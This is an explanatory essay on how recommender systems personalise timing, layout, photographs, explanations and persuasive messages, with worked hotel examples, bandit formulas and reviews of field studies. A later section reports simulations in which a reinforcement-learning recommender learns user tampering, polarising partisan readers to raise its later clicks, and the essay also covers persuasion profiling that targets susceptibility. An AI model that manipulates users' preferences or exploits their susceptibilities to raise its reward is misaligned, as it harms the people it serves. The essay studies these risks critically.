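# How personalised interaction, content and explanations in recommender systems influence users

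## What a recommender can personalise besides the list of items

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person from a larger catalogue, such as films, songs, news stories, groceries or hotel rooms. Large sites have too many items for anyone to look through, so most users see only the part of the catalogue that the recommender shows them. The system can also personalise when the items appear, the controls and questions around them, each item's photograph and description, and the reason given for recommending it. Any of these can change what people choose, even when the list stays the same.

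### From user profile to recorded response

A recommender adapts its output using a user profile, which is the information it has recorded or inferred about a person. According to *How we work* (2025), Booking.com uses the destination, dates and number of guests that the user enters, their past searches and reservations, and the country they are browsing from. Other people's behaviour can fill some gaps in this profile. If one customer often books in Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and another books in those cities as well as Berlin and Madrid, the system may predict that the first customer would like Berlin and Madrid too.

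A recommender usually takes several stages to get from the profile to a handful of items. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, uses YouTube as an example. A fast, rough model cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands of candidates. A slower, more precise model then scores these and selects about ten. Finally, re-ranking removes items the user has disliked and moves fresher ones up. The main reason for using stages is speed. Zou and Sun (2025) point out in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* that a method that needs minutes to return better results is impractical on a live site.

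Some companies are now merging the stages. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) describes recommenders that generate recommendations as a sequence, roughly as a language model generates text. Tencent's framework in *TGR* (2026) includes a model meant to replace the whole chain, although its ranking component still scores items one by one. Users still receive a list and respond to it, much as before.

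The score normally predicts something the user will do. Zou and Sun separate recommenders that aim at transactions, such as purchases and bookings, from those that aim at consumption, measured by clicks and watch time. Neither clicks nor sales alone make a good target for a shop, because people click on things they can't afford, and a page of cheap items may sell well but bring in little. Shops therefore also track the total value of what they sell. According to *E2E-GRec* (2025), making money is one of the usual goals of re-ranking, along with diversity and fairness.

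Once the page appears, the system records which hotels the user opens, which one they book and whether they cancel. It uses these records to update the user's profile and each hotel's ranking. On Booking.com, a hotel reaches the top of the default ranking by doing well on clicks, bookings, and bookings minus cancellations, and the commission it pays can also count. The company says a high click-through rate usually means that a hotel makes a good first impression, for instance through its images or description. A photograph can therefore change a hotel's future rank by affecting how many people click, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the photograph alone.

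### The channels of influence

*Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) describes three channels through which recommenders influence behaviour. The first is choice architecture, a term from behavioural economics for how options are selected and arranged for the person choosing. The second is personalisation of both the recommended content and the recommendation context, which includes how the user may interact with the system. The third is any explanations that accompany the recommendations.

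This division doesn't measure how much each channel contributes, and real features often belong to two channels at once. For example, a line under a hotel's name such as "quiet rooms, as you prefer" describes the hotel and also gives a reason for recommending it. The division is still useful because a designer can often change one channel without changing the others.

In much of the technical literature, "context" means the user's circumstances. *A Systematic Review on Context-Aware Recommender Systems using Deep Learning and Embeddings* (2020) gives time, place and company as examples, since a person may want different things at different hours or with different people. *A Study on Enhancing User Engagement by Employing Gamified Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a shop that uses this kind of context to change the list of items, giving sun cream more weight on hot days. The recommendation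 context, by contrast, is the way a recommendation reaches the user, including its timing, the interface, the dialogue around it and the ways the user can respond. A system may use the hour of the day as an input when it picks hotels, but if it also picks the hour at which to send them, that hour is part of the recommendation context.

### Two people, four hotels

Suppose Nora and Paul each want two nights in Porto in May. A travel site shows them both the same four hotels, in the same order and at the same prices: the Station at €90, the Garden at €120, the Old Town at €140 and the Harbour at €165. The Garden has a pool and is twenty minutes from the centre by tram. The Old Town is central and noisy. Nora and Paul have the same tastes and budget, and would choose the same hotel if they saw identical pages.

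A recommender can personalise the timing of its recommendations and the dialogue around them. Nora searches in her lunch break and gets all four hotels on one page, with a row of filters above them. Paul gets a message from a chat assistant at eleven at night. It asks whether he would rather be central or have a quiet room, then shows him one of the four, the Station, with a button to book it. If he continues, he sees the other three in the same order Nora saw them.

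He may well not keep going. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) models hotel search as a series of decisions between scrolling on, opening a hotel's page and stopping, where scrolling and opening each take some effort. In the Expedia searches it analyses, people opened only 1.14 hotels per search on average. A dialogue that presents hotels one at a time makes the Harbour take more effort to reach. The assistant's question also draws Paul's attention to noise and location, and leaves out price. Paul might book the Station because it came first and had a button, or rule out the Old Town over street noise that Nora never thought about.

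Layout alone can influence what users choose. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) summarises an experiment in which list order affected which websites people chose, and a grid layout substantially weakened the effect.

Travel sites already personalise some controls, such as search filters. The travel search site momondo recommends filters based partly on past behaviour. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) reports an online test of a new method for suggesting filters, in which searches with filters rose by 9.8% and uncancelled bookings by 0.28%. The increase in bookings is small, but probably worthwhile on a site of Airbnb's size. However, it isn't purely an effect of the interface, because filters remove listings from view, so people who followed the suggestions also saw different lists.

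A recommender can also show Nora and Paul the same page at the same hour and change only the pictures and descriptions. For the Garden hotel, Nora sees a photograph of the pool and text that mentions the trees. Paul sees a photograph of a desk by a window and text that gives the tram time to the centre. Everything they see is true, but Nora may think the Garden is the obvious holiday hotel, while Paul may think it is a dull place to work and scroll past.

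There is decent evidence that pictures affect demand for places to stay. *What Makes a Good Image?* followed 7,423 Airbnb properties over 16 months and found 8.98% higher occupancy where Airbnb's photographers, rather than the hosts, had taken the pictures. *Estimating and Exploiting the Impact of Photo Layout* found that the cover image has a significantly larger effect than the other photographs, and that a high-quality bedroom picture works best as the cover. Both results concern better photographs in general, so they don't show whether fitting the photograph to the viewer adds anything.

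A small experiment comes closer to the case of Nora and Paul. In *Visual photography's influences on hotel selection*, Sánchez-Torres, Palacio-López and colleagues asked people to choose among three hotels for a beach, city or country trip. In the groups where only one hotel's photographs matched the trip, every participant chose that hotel, while in the control groups the choices spread across all three. But each group had only about a dozen people, and on a real site every hotel near a beach shows the beach, so the unanimous result is a poor guide to the size of the effect there. Airbnb's method for choosing cover photographs, described in *OptiCover* (2026), adapts them to the setting in which they appear and leaves personal preferences, such as families' liking for pool pictures in summer, to future work.

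In the last case, the two pages are identical except for one line under the Old Town. Nora reads that she liked small hotels in Lisbon and Seville, and Paul reads that three of his friends have stayed there. Nora can check her line against her own memory, while Paul has to decide how much he trusts his friends' taste. If he trusts it a good deal, he may stop looking.

*Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) tested lines like Paul's on music recommendations. Participants saw recommended artists with very little information besides a social explanation, and rated how likely they were to try each one. Ratings varied with the kind of explanation, and some explanations did not persuade. Participants also interpreted the same sort of line quite differently, which is a reason to personalise it. But saying you are likely to try an artist takes less commitment than booking a hotel, and a hotel page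 also shows a price, a photograph and a review score, so I expect the line to have a weaker effect there.

 Neither line has to describe how the software picked the Old Town, because a system can produce its stated reason separately from its ranking.

### Nudge, persuasion and manipulation

A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts choices, without removing any option or changing its price. Persuasion is an attempt to change what people think or do through reasons or appeals, without coercion or deception. Deldjoo and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean influence that is harder to resist than a nudge, though others define it differently.

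The pool photograph is a nudge, and the line about Paul's friends is persuasion, as long as they did stay at the Old Town. The late-night booking button looks like a nudge, but whether it is manipulation depends on how easily a tired person can decline it and see the other hotels.

This sense of "nudge" is looser than the original. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008, meant changes that help people make better decisions. Deldjoo and colleagues likewise require a nudge to fit the user's underlying preferences, and call influence that does not fit them exploitation. But companies also use nudges for other purposes. Jesse and Jannach give the common example of airline websites that use the same techniques to sell optional extras. The looser definition does not require a nudge to benefit the user, so the benefit has to be checked for each nudge.

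Jesse and Jannach also accept that nudging and persuasion overlap, and they count some nudges as part of any ranked list, since ranking puts some options first and hides others. They repeat a point from earlier work on digital nudging that no presentation is entirely neutral. This matters for every experiment in the field. Somebody has to choose a photograph of the Garden, for example, so the effect of the pool picture can only be measured against another picture or none.

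### Why the list has to stay fixed

Position on a list strongly influences choice, but its effect is hard to separate from that of quality because sites put the most relevant hotels at the top. In Expedia data from 2012 and 2013, about 30% of the searches showed hotels in random order, which removes this problem. From 51,510 such searches, Greminger estimates that moving a hotel up by one place adds 0.14 percentage points to its chance of a click. Moving it from the middle of an average list to the top, a rise of 13 places, adds 1.82 points, or about 40% of the average click-through rate of 4.39%. The same move adds 0.104 points to the chance of a booking, or about 38% of the average of 0.27%. Multiplying by 13 assumes that every place adds the same amount, although clicks fall off unevenly down the page.

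A researcher can't simply subtract this average from the results of a photograph test, because the effect of position differs between hotels. The gain in bookings from moving up one place is about 80% smaller for a hotel at the 90th percentile of price than for one at the 10th, with other attributes equal. In the Porto example, moving up would probably increase bookings more for the Station than for the Harbour.

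*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used the same Expedia experiment and found that rank affects which hotels people look at, but not whether they buy once they have looked. A cover photograph also has much of its effect before the user opens a hotel's page, so the effects of rank and photographs can look alike in click data.

Some notation makes the problem plain. Let $P(h \mid L, d)$ be the probability that a person chooses hotel $h$ from list $L$ when the photographs are $d$, with timing, dialogue and explanations unchanged. If a site replaces photographs $d_0$ with $d_1$, and the list moves from $L_0$ to $L_1$ as a result, the total change is

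$$P(h \mid L_1, d_1) - P(h \mid L_0, d_0) = [P(h \mid L_0, d_1) - P(h \mid L_0, d_0)] + [P(h \mid L_1, d_1) - P(h \mid L_0, d_1)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the photographs with the list fixed, and the second is the effect of the new ranking. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pool picture raises the Garden's share of bookings from 20% to 24%. The extra clicks then move the Garden from second place to first, which raises its share to 30%. A before-and-after comparison would give a ten-point rise, but only four points of it are the picture's direct effect. The company may care only about the total rise, which is a sensible measure for its purposes, but the four-point rise is the right measure of how far the picture itself changed people's choices.

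The size of the second bracket can also depend on the presentation. Jesse and Jannach summarise an experiment on secure networks in which colours that made the safer options stand out changed people's choices, but reordering the options did not. Combining the two had the strongest effect. Adding up separate estimates for order and colour could have missed this combined effect.

To hold the list fixed, an experimenter who starts everyone from the same four hotels must therefore also assign people to versions at random, keep the items, order and prices the same in each version, and stop new clicks from changing the ranking until the test is over. Airbnb's cover-photograph system happens to meet part of this condition because it cannot change the order of the listing cards. *OptiCover* treats that as a limitation and proposes ranking listings and photographs jointly, which might well increase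 bookings but would make the effect of the photographs harder to isolate.

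## How a system learns what moves each person

A site can keep its list of recommendations fixed, change a photograph, a line of text or the timing of a message, and record which version worked on whom. With enough visitors, it can then give each person the version most likely to work on them. The same procedure applies to all three because it needs only a set of versions and a response to measure.

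### Choosing, measuring and updating

Suppose a designer writes several versions of a message. When someone opens the page, the system looks up their profile, $x$, picks a version, $a$, and records the response, $Y$, which might be 1 for a booking and 0 for no booking. It then updates its estimate of how well that version works on people with similar profiles. Once the estimates are good enough, the rule for choosing is

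$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a E[Y \mid x, a].$$

In words, a person with profile $x$ gets the version with the highest expected response.

The choice of $Y$ often matters more than the rule. Clicks are a common choice because they arrive within seconds. In the field study of health messages in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants rated each day how helpful their message had been, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system was trained on that rating alone. Given the same people and the same messages, a system trained on helpfulness may choose differently from one trained on clicks.

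The estimates also depend on what the system has already tried. If a travel site has only ever shown families the Garden's pool, it has no record of how families respond to the desk by the window. A method called a contextual bandit fills such gaps as it runs. It uses each person's profile to choose a version and gets a response to that version only. Sometimes it picks a version with a poor or uncertain record to learn more about it, which is called exploration. During exploration, some people receive a message that the system predicts will do worse.

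Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, used a bandit called LinUCB to choose push notifications for an online marketplace. LinUCB explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In simplified form, it picks the version with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a(x) + c\, s_a(x),$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a(x)$ is the estimated response, $s_a(x)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $c$ sets how much the system explores. As responses come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the bonus shrinks with it. Another method, randomised probability matching, draws a random value from the plausible range of each version's success rate and shows the version with the highest draw. A version with few trials has a wide range, so it wins some of the draws even when its average is lower.

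### Uplift, with an invented example

A high response doesn't mean that the message caused it. Somebody who has already decided on the Garden will probably book it whatever the page says. Uplift measures the difference that a message makes:

$$u(x, a) = E[Y \mid x, a] - E[Y \mid x, a_0],$$

where $a_0$ is a reference version, such as a plain description or no message at all. For any one person, the version with the highest expected response also has the highest uplift, because the same reference value comes off every version. But the two measures can rank people differently. A site that can afford to send only a thousand discounts would waste many of them on people who were going to book anyway if it ranked customers by expected response.

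The figures in the following table are invented. A travel site shows the same four hotels to planners, who book months ahead, and late bookers, who book the week before they travel. It tries three true messages under the Garden. Clicks are per 100 people, and everyone who clicks makes a booking. Satisfaction is the average rating out of 10 after the stay.

| Message | Planners: clicks | Planners: uplift | Planners: satisfaction | Late bookers: clicks | Late bookers: uplift | Late bookers: satisfaction |
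|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pool, twenty minutes by tram" (reference) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| "Forty people booked this week" | 9 | +3 | 8 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| "Only two rooms left" | 5 | −1 | 8 | 12 | +6 | 6 |

If $Y$ is a click, the rule gives planners the line about forty bookings and late bookers the line about two rooms. Late bookers then make twice as many bookings as with the plain description, but their average satisfaction falls from 8 to 6. If the six who would have booked anyway still book and still give the hotel an 8, the six extra people must have given it a 4 on average, since $(6 \times 8 + 6 \times 4)/12 = 6$, so the message mostly brought in people who would have been better off staying somewhere else.

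Now suppose that anyone who doesn't book the Garden would find another hotel they'd rate 7. The site could set $Y$ to satisfaction with the Garden minus 7 for people who book, and to zero for those who don't. Among late bookers, the plain description gains 6 points per 100 people, the line about forty bookings gains 7, and the line about two rooms loses 12. Among planners, the three messages gain 6, 9 and 5 points. With the same rule, the site would now show both groups the line about forty bookings, so the message would no longer be personalised.

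Real sites rarely have satisfaction ratings in time to learn from them. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with purchases and similar outcomes, which took weeks to arrive, so they trained on a faster stand-in. They also built a simulation to show how badly a stand-in can fail. In the simulation, the stand-in and the real outcome had a correlation of 0.77 across individual users, yet the message that scored best on the stand-in was the worst on the real outcome. A system that maximised the stand-in did 50% worse than one that chose at random. Lee and colleagues designed the simulation to produce this failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. In their live system, the stand-in and the real outcome also tended to rank the messages in opposite orders, but with only five messages that could easily be chance.

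### Preferences and susceptibilities

The bandit rule can match items to people's preferences. If Nora likes to swim, a system that learns to show her hotels with pools is doing what most people want from a recommender. The rule can also learn that late bookers respond to "only two rooms left" and show them that line. This is susceptibility targeting, which means choosing a message or design because it moves a person most, whether or not the item suits them.

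Swapping the hotel can show whether the system has learned a person's preferences or only what persuades them. If it would use the same scarcity message for the Station or the Harbour, it has learned how the person responds to scarcity but nothing about where they would like to stay. Click data alone can't distinguish the two kinds of learning, because both appear as a higher $E[Y \mid x, a]$. A pool photograph that raises clicks among families may show them something useful about the hotel, or it may just be a more attractive picture.

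Researchers study susceptibility targeting under the name "persuasion profiling". *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) defines a persuasion profile as a collection of the expected effects of different influence strategies on one individual. Most of the strategies come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority (citing an expert), consensus (pointing to the many other people who have made the same choice) and scarcity (warning that the offer may run out). These strategies don't depend on what is for sale, so a shop could in principle learn from Paul's book purchases that consensus works on him, then use it to sell him a hotel room.

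### How much people differ

Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, ran two experiments to measure these differences. In the first, 179 students rated 14 science-fiction novels, each shown with a supposed reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!", or a neutral control message. Authority and consensus messages raised ratings on average, while scarcity messages had no significant effect. But for 41.3% of participants, the estimated effect of consensus was negative. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, because each person's estimate rests on a few ratings. The effect was significantly negative for 23 people (12.8%).

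Some of this variation could have come from people's mood on the day. To check this, the second experiment had 70 students use a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart, and each rated 18 books. The differences between people persisted across the sessions and were nearly as large as before. Age, gender and personality questionnaires explained some of them, but a model that also used each person's own responses fitted the data better. The experiment supports the claim that one strategy reliably works better than another on a given person, but without control messages it can't show that a strategy reliably puts that person off. The participants were also students rating books they didn't have to buy, and two weeks is a short period for testing stability.

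### Do persuasion profiles work?

Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, implemented the full learning loop in a commercial service. Its customers wore activity monitors and had to connect them to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who hadn't done so for three days got a reminder email, and another after six days. Some emails included a line based on authority, consensus or scarcity, and others had no such line. An email counted as a success if the recipient connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the message.

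The system started with an expected success rate $\mu$ for each kind of message and gave this starting guess the weight of $M$ observations. After $k$ successes in $n$ emails, its new estimate for that person was

$$\frac{k + M\mu}{n + M}.$$

The starting guess for authority was 52%, and the uncertainty the researchers chose implies that this guess carried the weight of about one and a half emails. A single ignored email would therefore cut the estimate to about 31%. The system chose the next message by randomised probability matching, so a strategy that failed once could still be tried again.

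The trial ran for six months in 2011 and compared four groups totalling 1,129 users. One group got the plain reminder, one got authority messages because these had scored best in a questionnaire, one got a random mix, and one got messages chosen by the adaptive system. The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, at 28.5%, followed by the adaptive system at 26.3%, the random mix at 25.6% and authority messages at 24.2%. These differences weren't statistically significant.

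All the messages became less effective as users received more reminders. The evidence for the adaptive system is that its messages lost their effect significantly more slowly than the plain or authority ones. The difference from the random mix was not significant ($p = 0.13$), so some of the benefit may have come from variety, since the adaptive and random groups both received different kinds of message. The system also had little to learn from, because the average user got only about nine reminders, spread over four kinds of message.

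A study of text messages to reduce snacking had a similar problem. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, 73 people received messages that matched their questionnaire scores, messages that didn't match, or a random selection, and the paper reported the largest drop in snacking with the matched messages. *Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) reanalysed the data for the 55 people who had filled in their food diaries often enough. Among them, unhealthy snacks fell by 0.44 a day with matched messages and by 0.67 with random ones, while mismatched messages made no significant difference.

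With groups of about twenty people, the study by Mayer and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that matched and random messages are equally effective. Their results are consistent with matched messages doing anything from 0.68 snacks a day worse than random ones to 0.22 better. Their suggestion that people get bored with a repeated strategy is plausible, and would also help to explain the email results. There is better evidence that the wrong message does worse than a mixture, so a system might gain most of the available benefit just by not repeating a strategy that fails.

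Lee and colleagues found another way to mistake variety for personalisation. If a team can't tell from its data which single message is best, it may pick a bad one for everybody. A system that sends a variety of messages avoids this mistake, so it can look better even if everyone has the same tastes. The researchers reproduced the effect in a simulation in which no message suited one kind of person better than another. To show that using profiles improves results, an experiment has to compare profile-based messages with both the best single message and a random mix, as the email trial nearly did.

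More favourable evidence comes from *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, in which Kaptein built persuasion profiles into an online shop and reported more revenue than with a non-adaptive version. A shop is closer to a commercial recommender than a reminder email is, but higher revenue doesn't show that customers bought things that suited them. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, 2015) describes three field deployments and two ways to build a profile, from questionnaires or from behaviour. Behaviour is the more practical source for a large site, because the site already collects the data and few customers would fill in a questionnaire about how to persuade them.

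*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a more recent study, found large average differences between kinds of exercise message but less reason to personalise them. Participants gave messages about the gains from exercise an average acceptance rating of 3.74 out of 5, against 2.93 for messages about the losses from inactivity. The study found only limited evidence that factors such as a person's confidence in their own ability changed which kind worked. These results suggest that a site should first look for a message that works well for most people. They don't rule out the stable differences that Kaptein and Eckles found, because Kaptein and Eckles also found that questionnaires missed much of the variation.

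I think the individual differences are probably real, but the gain from exploiting them is still uncertain and may be modest. The early trials had little data per person, while a large platform can collect thousands of responses from one user. That much data should make profiles more accurate, but it won't help if people tire of whichever strategy works on them.

### When the system can gain by changing the user

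The systems described so far choose one message at a time and learn from the response. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward over a series of actions. Such a system can make recommendations that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later. It might show an unfamiliar kind of music for a week because the user could come to love it. But it could also increase its total reward by making the user easier to please or more predictable.

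*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes user tampering, in which a recommendation changes a user's preferences, and this changes what they later click on in a way that raises the system's reward. Tampering is learnable if the system can increase its reward this way. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations could not affect preferences.

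Their simulation has five invented users, who each receive 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. Every article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

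The system learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the series, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, whose preferences the system couldn't shift, mostly got centrist articles. The system used the same stages with partisan users it hadn't been trained on.

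Showing the strongly left-wing user right-wing articles first gets more clicks only if the series is long enough. Suppose that each right-wing article has a 10% chance of a click, and that eight of them raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would get $8 \times 0.1 + 22 \times 0.75 = 17.3$. Over a series of only ten articles, the detour would get 2.3 clicks instead of 4. It gets more clicks once the series reaches 15 articles, but a system that maximises only the next click would take it only while exploring.

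The simulated system could have earned a similar reward without tampering, through a cruder strategy that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a safer one worked about as well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side and would also have polarised partisan users a little.

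One proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted from the user's original preferences, so that changing those preferences doesn't increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change for their own reasons. With this fix, someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

Other simulations provide weaker evidence than they might seem to. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, rewarded a simulated recommender for shifting users' political beliefs, to explore what a designer could do on purpose. He says the work isn't meant to prove that current systems do this, or even that they could. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate users of a film site that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, the simulated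 users tended to rate those genres higher. But the models' training data probably included descriptions of the effect of repeated exposure, so their ratings may reproduce the theory instead of testing it.

All of this evidence for user tampering comes from simulations in which the researchers decided how people's preferences could change. It shows that a system could learn to tamper if real people respond roughly as the simulated ones do. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add that a system may have an incentive to influence people without acting on it, for example because it has too little data or its training produces a different strategy. Whether such influence would count as manipulation if the system had no intent is a separate question.

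### Evidence from a live platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use, so it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user could get at most one video through this boost. The researchers analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups.

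During the campaign week, late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and it had little data to correct this because it rarely showed them any. The reminders worked as forced exploration. People responded to the celebrities, and the system learned from those responses and recommended more similar videos. Its usual score combined predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, and did not reflect the campaign's aim of getting people to sleep.

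These are large effects for at most one boosted clip per person, and only 18.5% of the treatment group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the control group. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on its size. But the experiment was randomised, and it shows that briefly changing what people see can affect them for weeks afterwards.

It isn't evidence of user tampering. The platform started the campaign, and nothing suggests that the recommender had learned to sacrifice clicks in order to change people's tastes. According to the researchers, the system discovered existing demand. Some people may also have acquired a taste for celebrity videos by watching more of them, which would look much the same in the usage data.

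Field evidence of tampering itself would be hard to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on real platforms are usually short and depend on the platform's policies, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have little reason to permit a study that might damage their reputation. The lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that tampering isn't happening. Even with access, a researcher would have to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender.

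## Personalising timing, interface and conversation

A learning system can test when to send a message, which box to tick by default and what a chatbot should ask first. Each of these choices can save people effort and also influence what they pick.

### When a notification arrives

A notification reaches people who weren't looking for anything, so its timing affects whether they make a choice at all. Someone may open a film suggestion on a train but swipe it away in a meeting. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Douyin, a Chinese short-video app with over a billion users, times its notifications.

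The system uses data about the user, the current time and the time of the last notification. Each time it runs for a particular person, one model decides whether to send a notification now, and another sets how long to wait before checking again, up to 24 hours. Both models learn from past records and aim for a high value of

$$\sum_j \left(r_j^+ - \lambda r_j^-\right),$$

where $r^+$ is a reward for the user becoming active in the app, $r^-$ is a penalty for events such as the user switching notifications off, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty. In training, $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 1, so a switch-off counted for at most as much as one return to the app. Douyin can change $\lambda$ later without retraining the models, which lets it trade visits today against the risk of losing permission to send notifications.

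In an online A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the system increased the number of days people used the app by 0.2843%, or about three extra days per thousand, and reduced the rate at which they turned off notifications by 1.9089%. The increase in use is tiny for one person but large for Douyin. The fall in people turning off notifications suggests that the new timing annoyed them less. But neither figure measures whether people were glad they had opened the app, and someone trying to watch fewer short videos might consider an extra day of use a loss.

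Changing what a notification contains has had effects of a similar size. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that in a test at Kuaishou, a rival video app, a new method for choosing the recommended videos raised daily active users by 0.126% and the click-through rate by 0.998%. The two tests used different apps and measures, so they can't show whether timing or content matters more.

Some of Douyin's notification rules clearly serve the user. The system sends no notifications for some minutes after the previous one, or after the person has opened the app unprompted. It can also notify people when a creator they follow starts a live broadcast, since the notification would be useless an hour later.

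### Hypernudges

A school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level gives every pupil the same nudge, and pupils can work out what it is doing by looking. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually adjusts using data about the person. A hypernudge is harder to inspect because other people may see different versions, and each version may change from one day to the next. Douyin's timing system comes close to a hypernudge, since each response changes the record it uses to make its next decision.

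A health app in Singapore uses this approach to support a goal that many users share. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes a system that sends personalised health messages to 1.1 million people. Staff write the message templates, and rules select which ones each person could receive. For example, some messages are only for over-60s who walked fewer than 5,000 steps in the past week. A model then ranks the candidates using more than 130 possible facts about people, including their age group, weight category and recent activity. If someone goes from 2,500 steps a day to 10,000, the system updates their record and chooses new messages to match.

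Chiam and colleagues report 6.17% more daily steps and 7.61% more minutes of exercise. People opened 13.1% of the messages, compared with 4% under baseline systems. These figures come from the company that makes the system. The gap in open rates also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because a new messaging system can improve the writing as well as the targeting. The system stops sending messages that users rate "not useful" and limits how many it sends each day.

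### Defaults and controls

A default is the option that takes effect unless the user changes it. A travel site could pre-select breakfast for Nora because she ordered it on her last three trips, which would save her a click. It could also pre-select breakfast for Paul because he rarely unticks boxes. Paul's default is susceptibility targeting, because it would work equally well for insurance or airport parking.

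Defaults are one of 87 nudging mechanisms in the survey by Jesse and Jannach. The table below gives the number of entries in each of the survey's four categories. The personalised versions in the last column are invented examples.

| Category | Entries | Example from the survey | A personalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision information: what people learn about the options | 42 | Warnings | Warning someone with a nut allergy about a recipe |
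| Decision structure: how the options are arranged | 22 | Defaults | Pre-selecting the type of seat a traveller usually books |
| Decision assistance: help in carrying out a plan | 12 | Reminders of a goal | Reminding a runner at the hour when they usually run |
| Social decision appeal: other people's views and behaviour | 11 | Referring to an opinion leader | Naming a reviewer whom the user already follows |

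Most of the 87 nudging mechanisms could be personalised in this way, but the 2020 survey found studies of only 18 of them in recommenders. The true number may have been somewhat higher, because the search could miss experiments that didn't use the word "nudge". Jesse and Jannach described personalised nudges as untapped potential, and noted that a system would need more information about each user's situation to provide them.

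Most of the existing tests were small and short. The median study had 100 participants, excluding two outliers, and only two papers, both by the same team, looked at long-term effects. Of the 11 papers with user studies, eight found that at least one nudge changed behaviour. But similar nudges sometimes had different results. The first study by the team that looked at long-term effects found that commuters often accepted messages suggesting greener routes, but its second detected no change in behaviour. In a study of online shopping, an emotional warning about incompatible products had an effect, but a plain one did not.

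A nudge can also change what people choose without making them choose the option it promotes. Jesse and Jannach describe an experiment in which recommending a particularly large backpack didn't lead more people to choose it, but people chose larger backpacks on average. Counting only sales of the recommended backpack would have missed this effect. Similarly, a personalised default that pre-selects a €165 room might make a €140 room look reasonable to someone who rejects the default.

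Defaults can encourage people to explore as well as to spend. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which a music tool randomly gave people either a representative or a personalised starting playlist. Nudges such as the starting playlist increased the diversity of the music people explored, at least at first. A personalised starting playlist is comfortable, but it may keep listeners close to what they already know.

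More recent work suggests that the gaps identified in the 2020 survey have only partly closed. According to *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), recommenders still mostly use nudges as cues placed beside the recommended item. There has been more progress on what researchers should measure. Jesse and Jannach found no study that asked whether participants felt manipulated. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026), which reviews 21 studies of nudging, lists qualities to check besides whether a nudge works, including whether people find it acceptable, how intrusive it is and how it affects their goals or well-being.

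It also matters who makes the change. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between customisation, adaptation and personalisation in robots, and the distinction applies just as well to screens. In customisation, users choose their own settings, for instance by telling an app not to send notifications after ten at night. In adaptation, the system responds to the situation without needing to know who the user is, as when a robot lowers its voice because people nearby are talking quietly. Personalisation relies on information about the individual. Customisation is easier to understand because people know what they asked for, but it takes time and confidence, and many never open the settings page.

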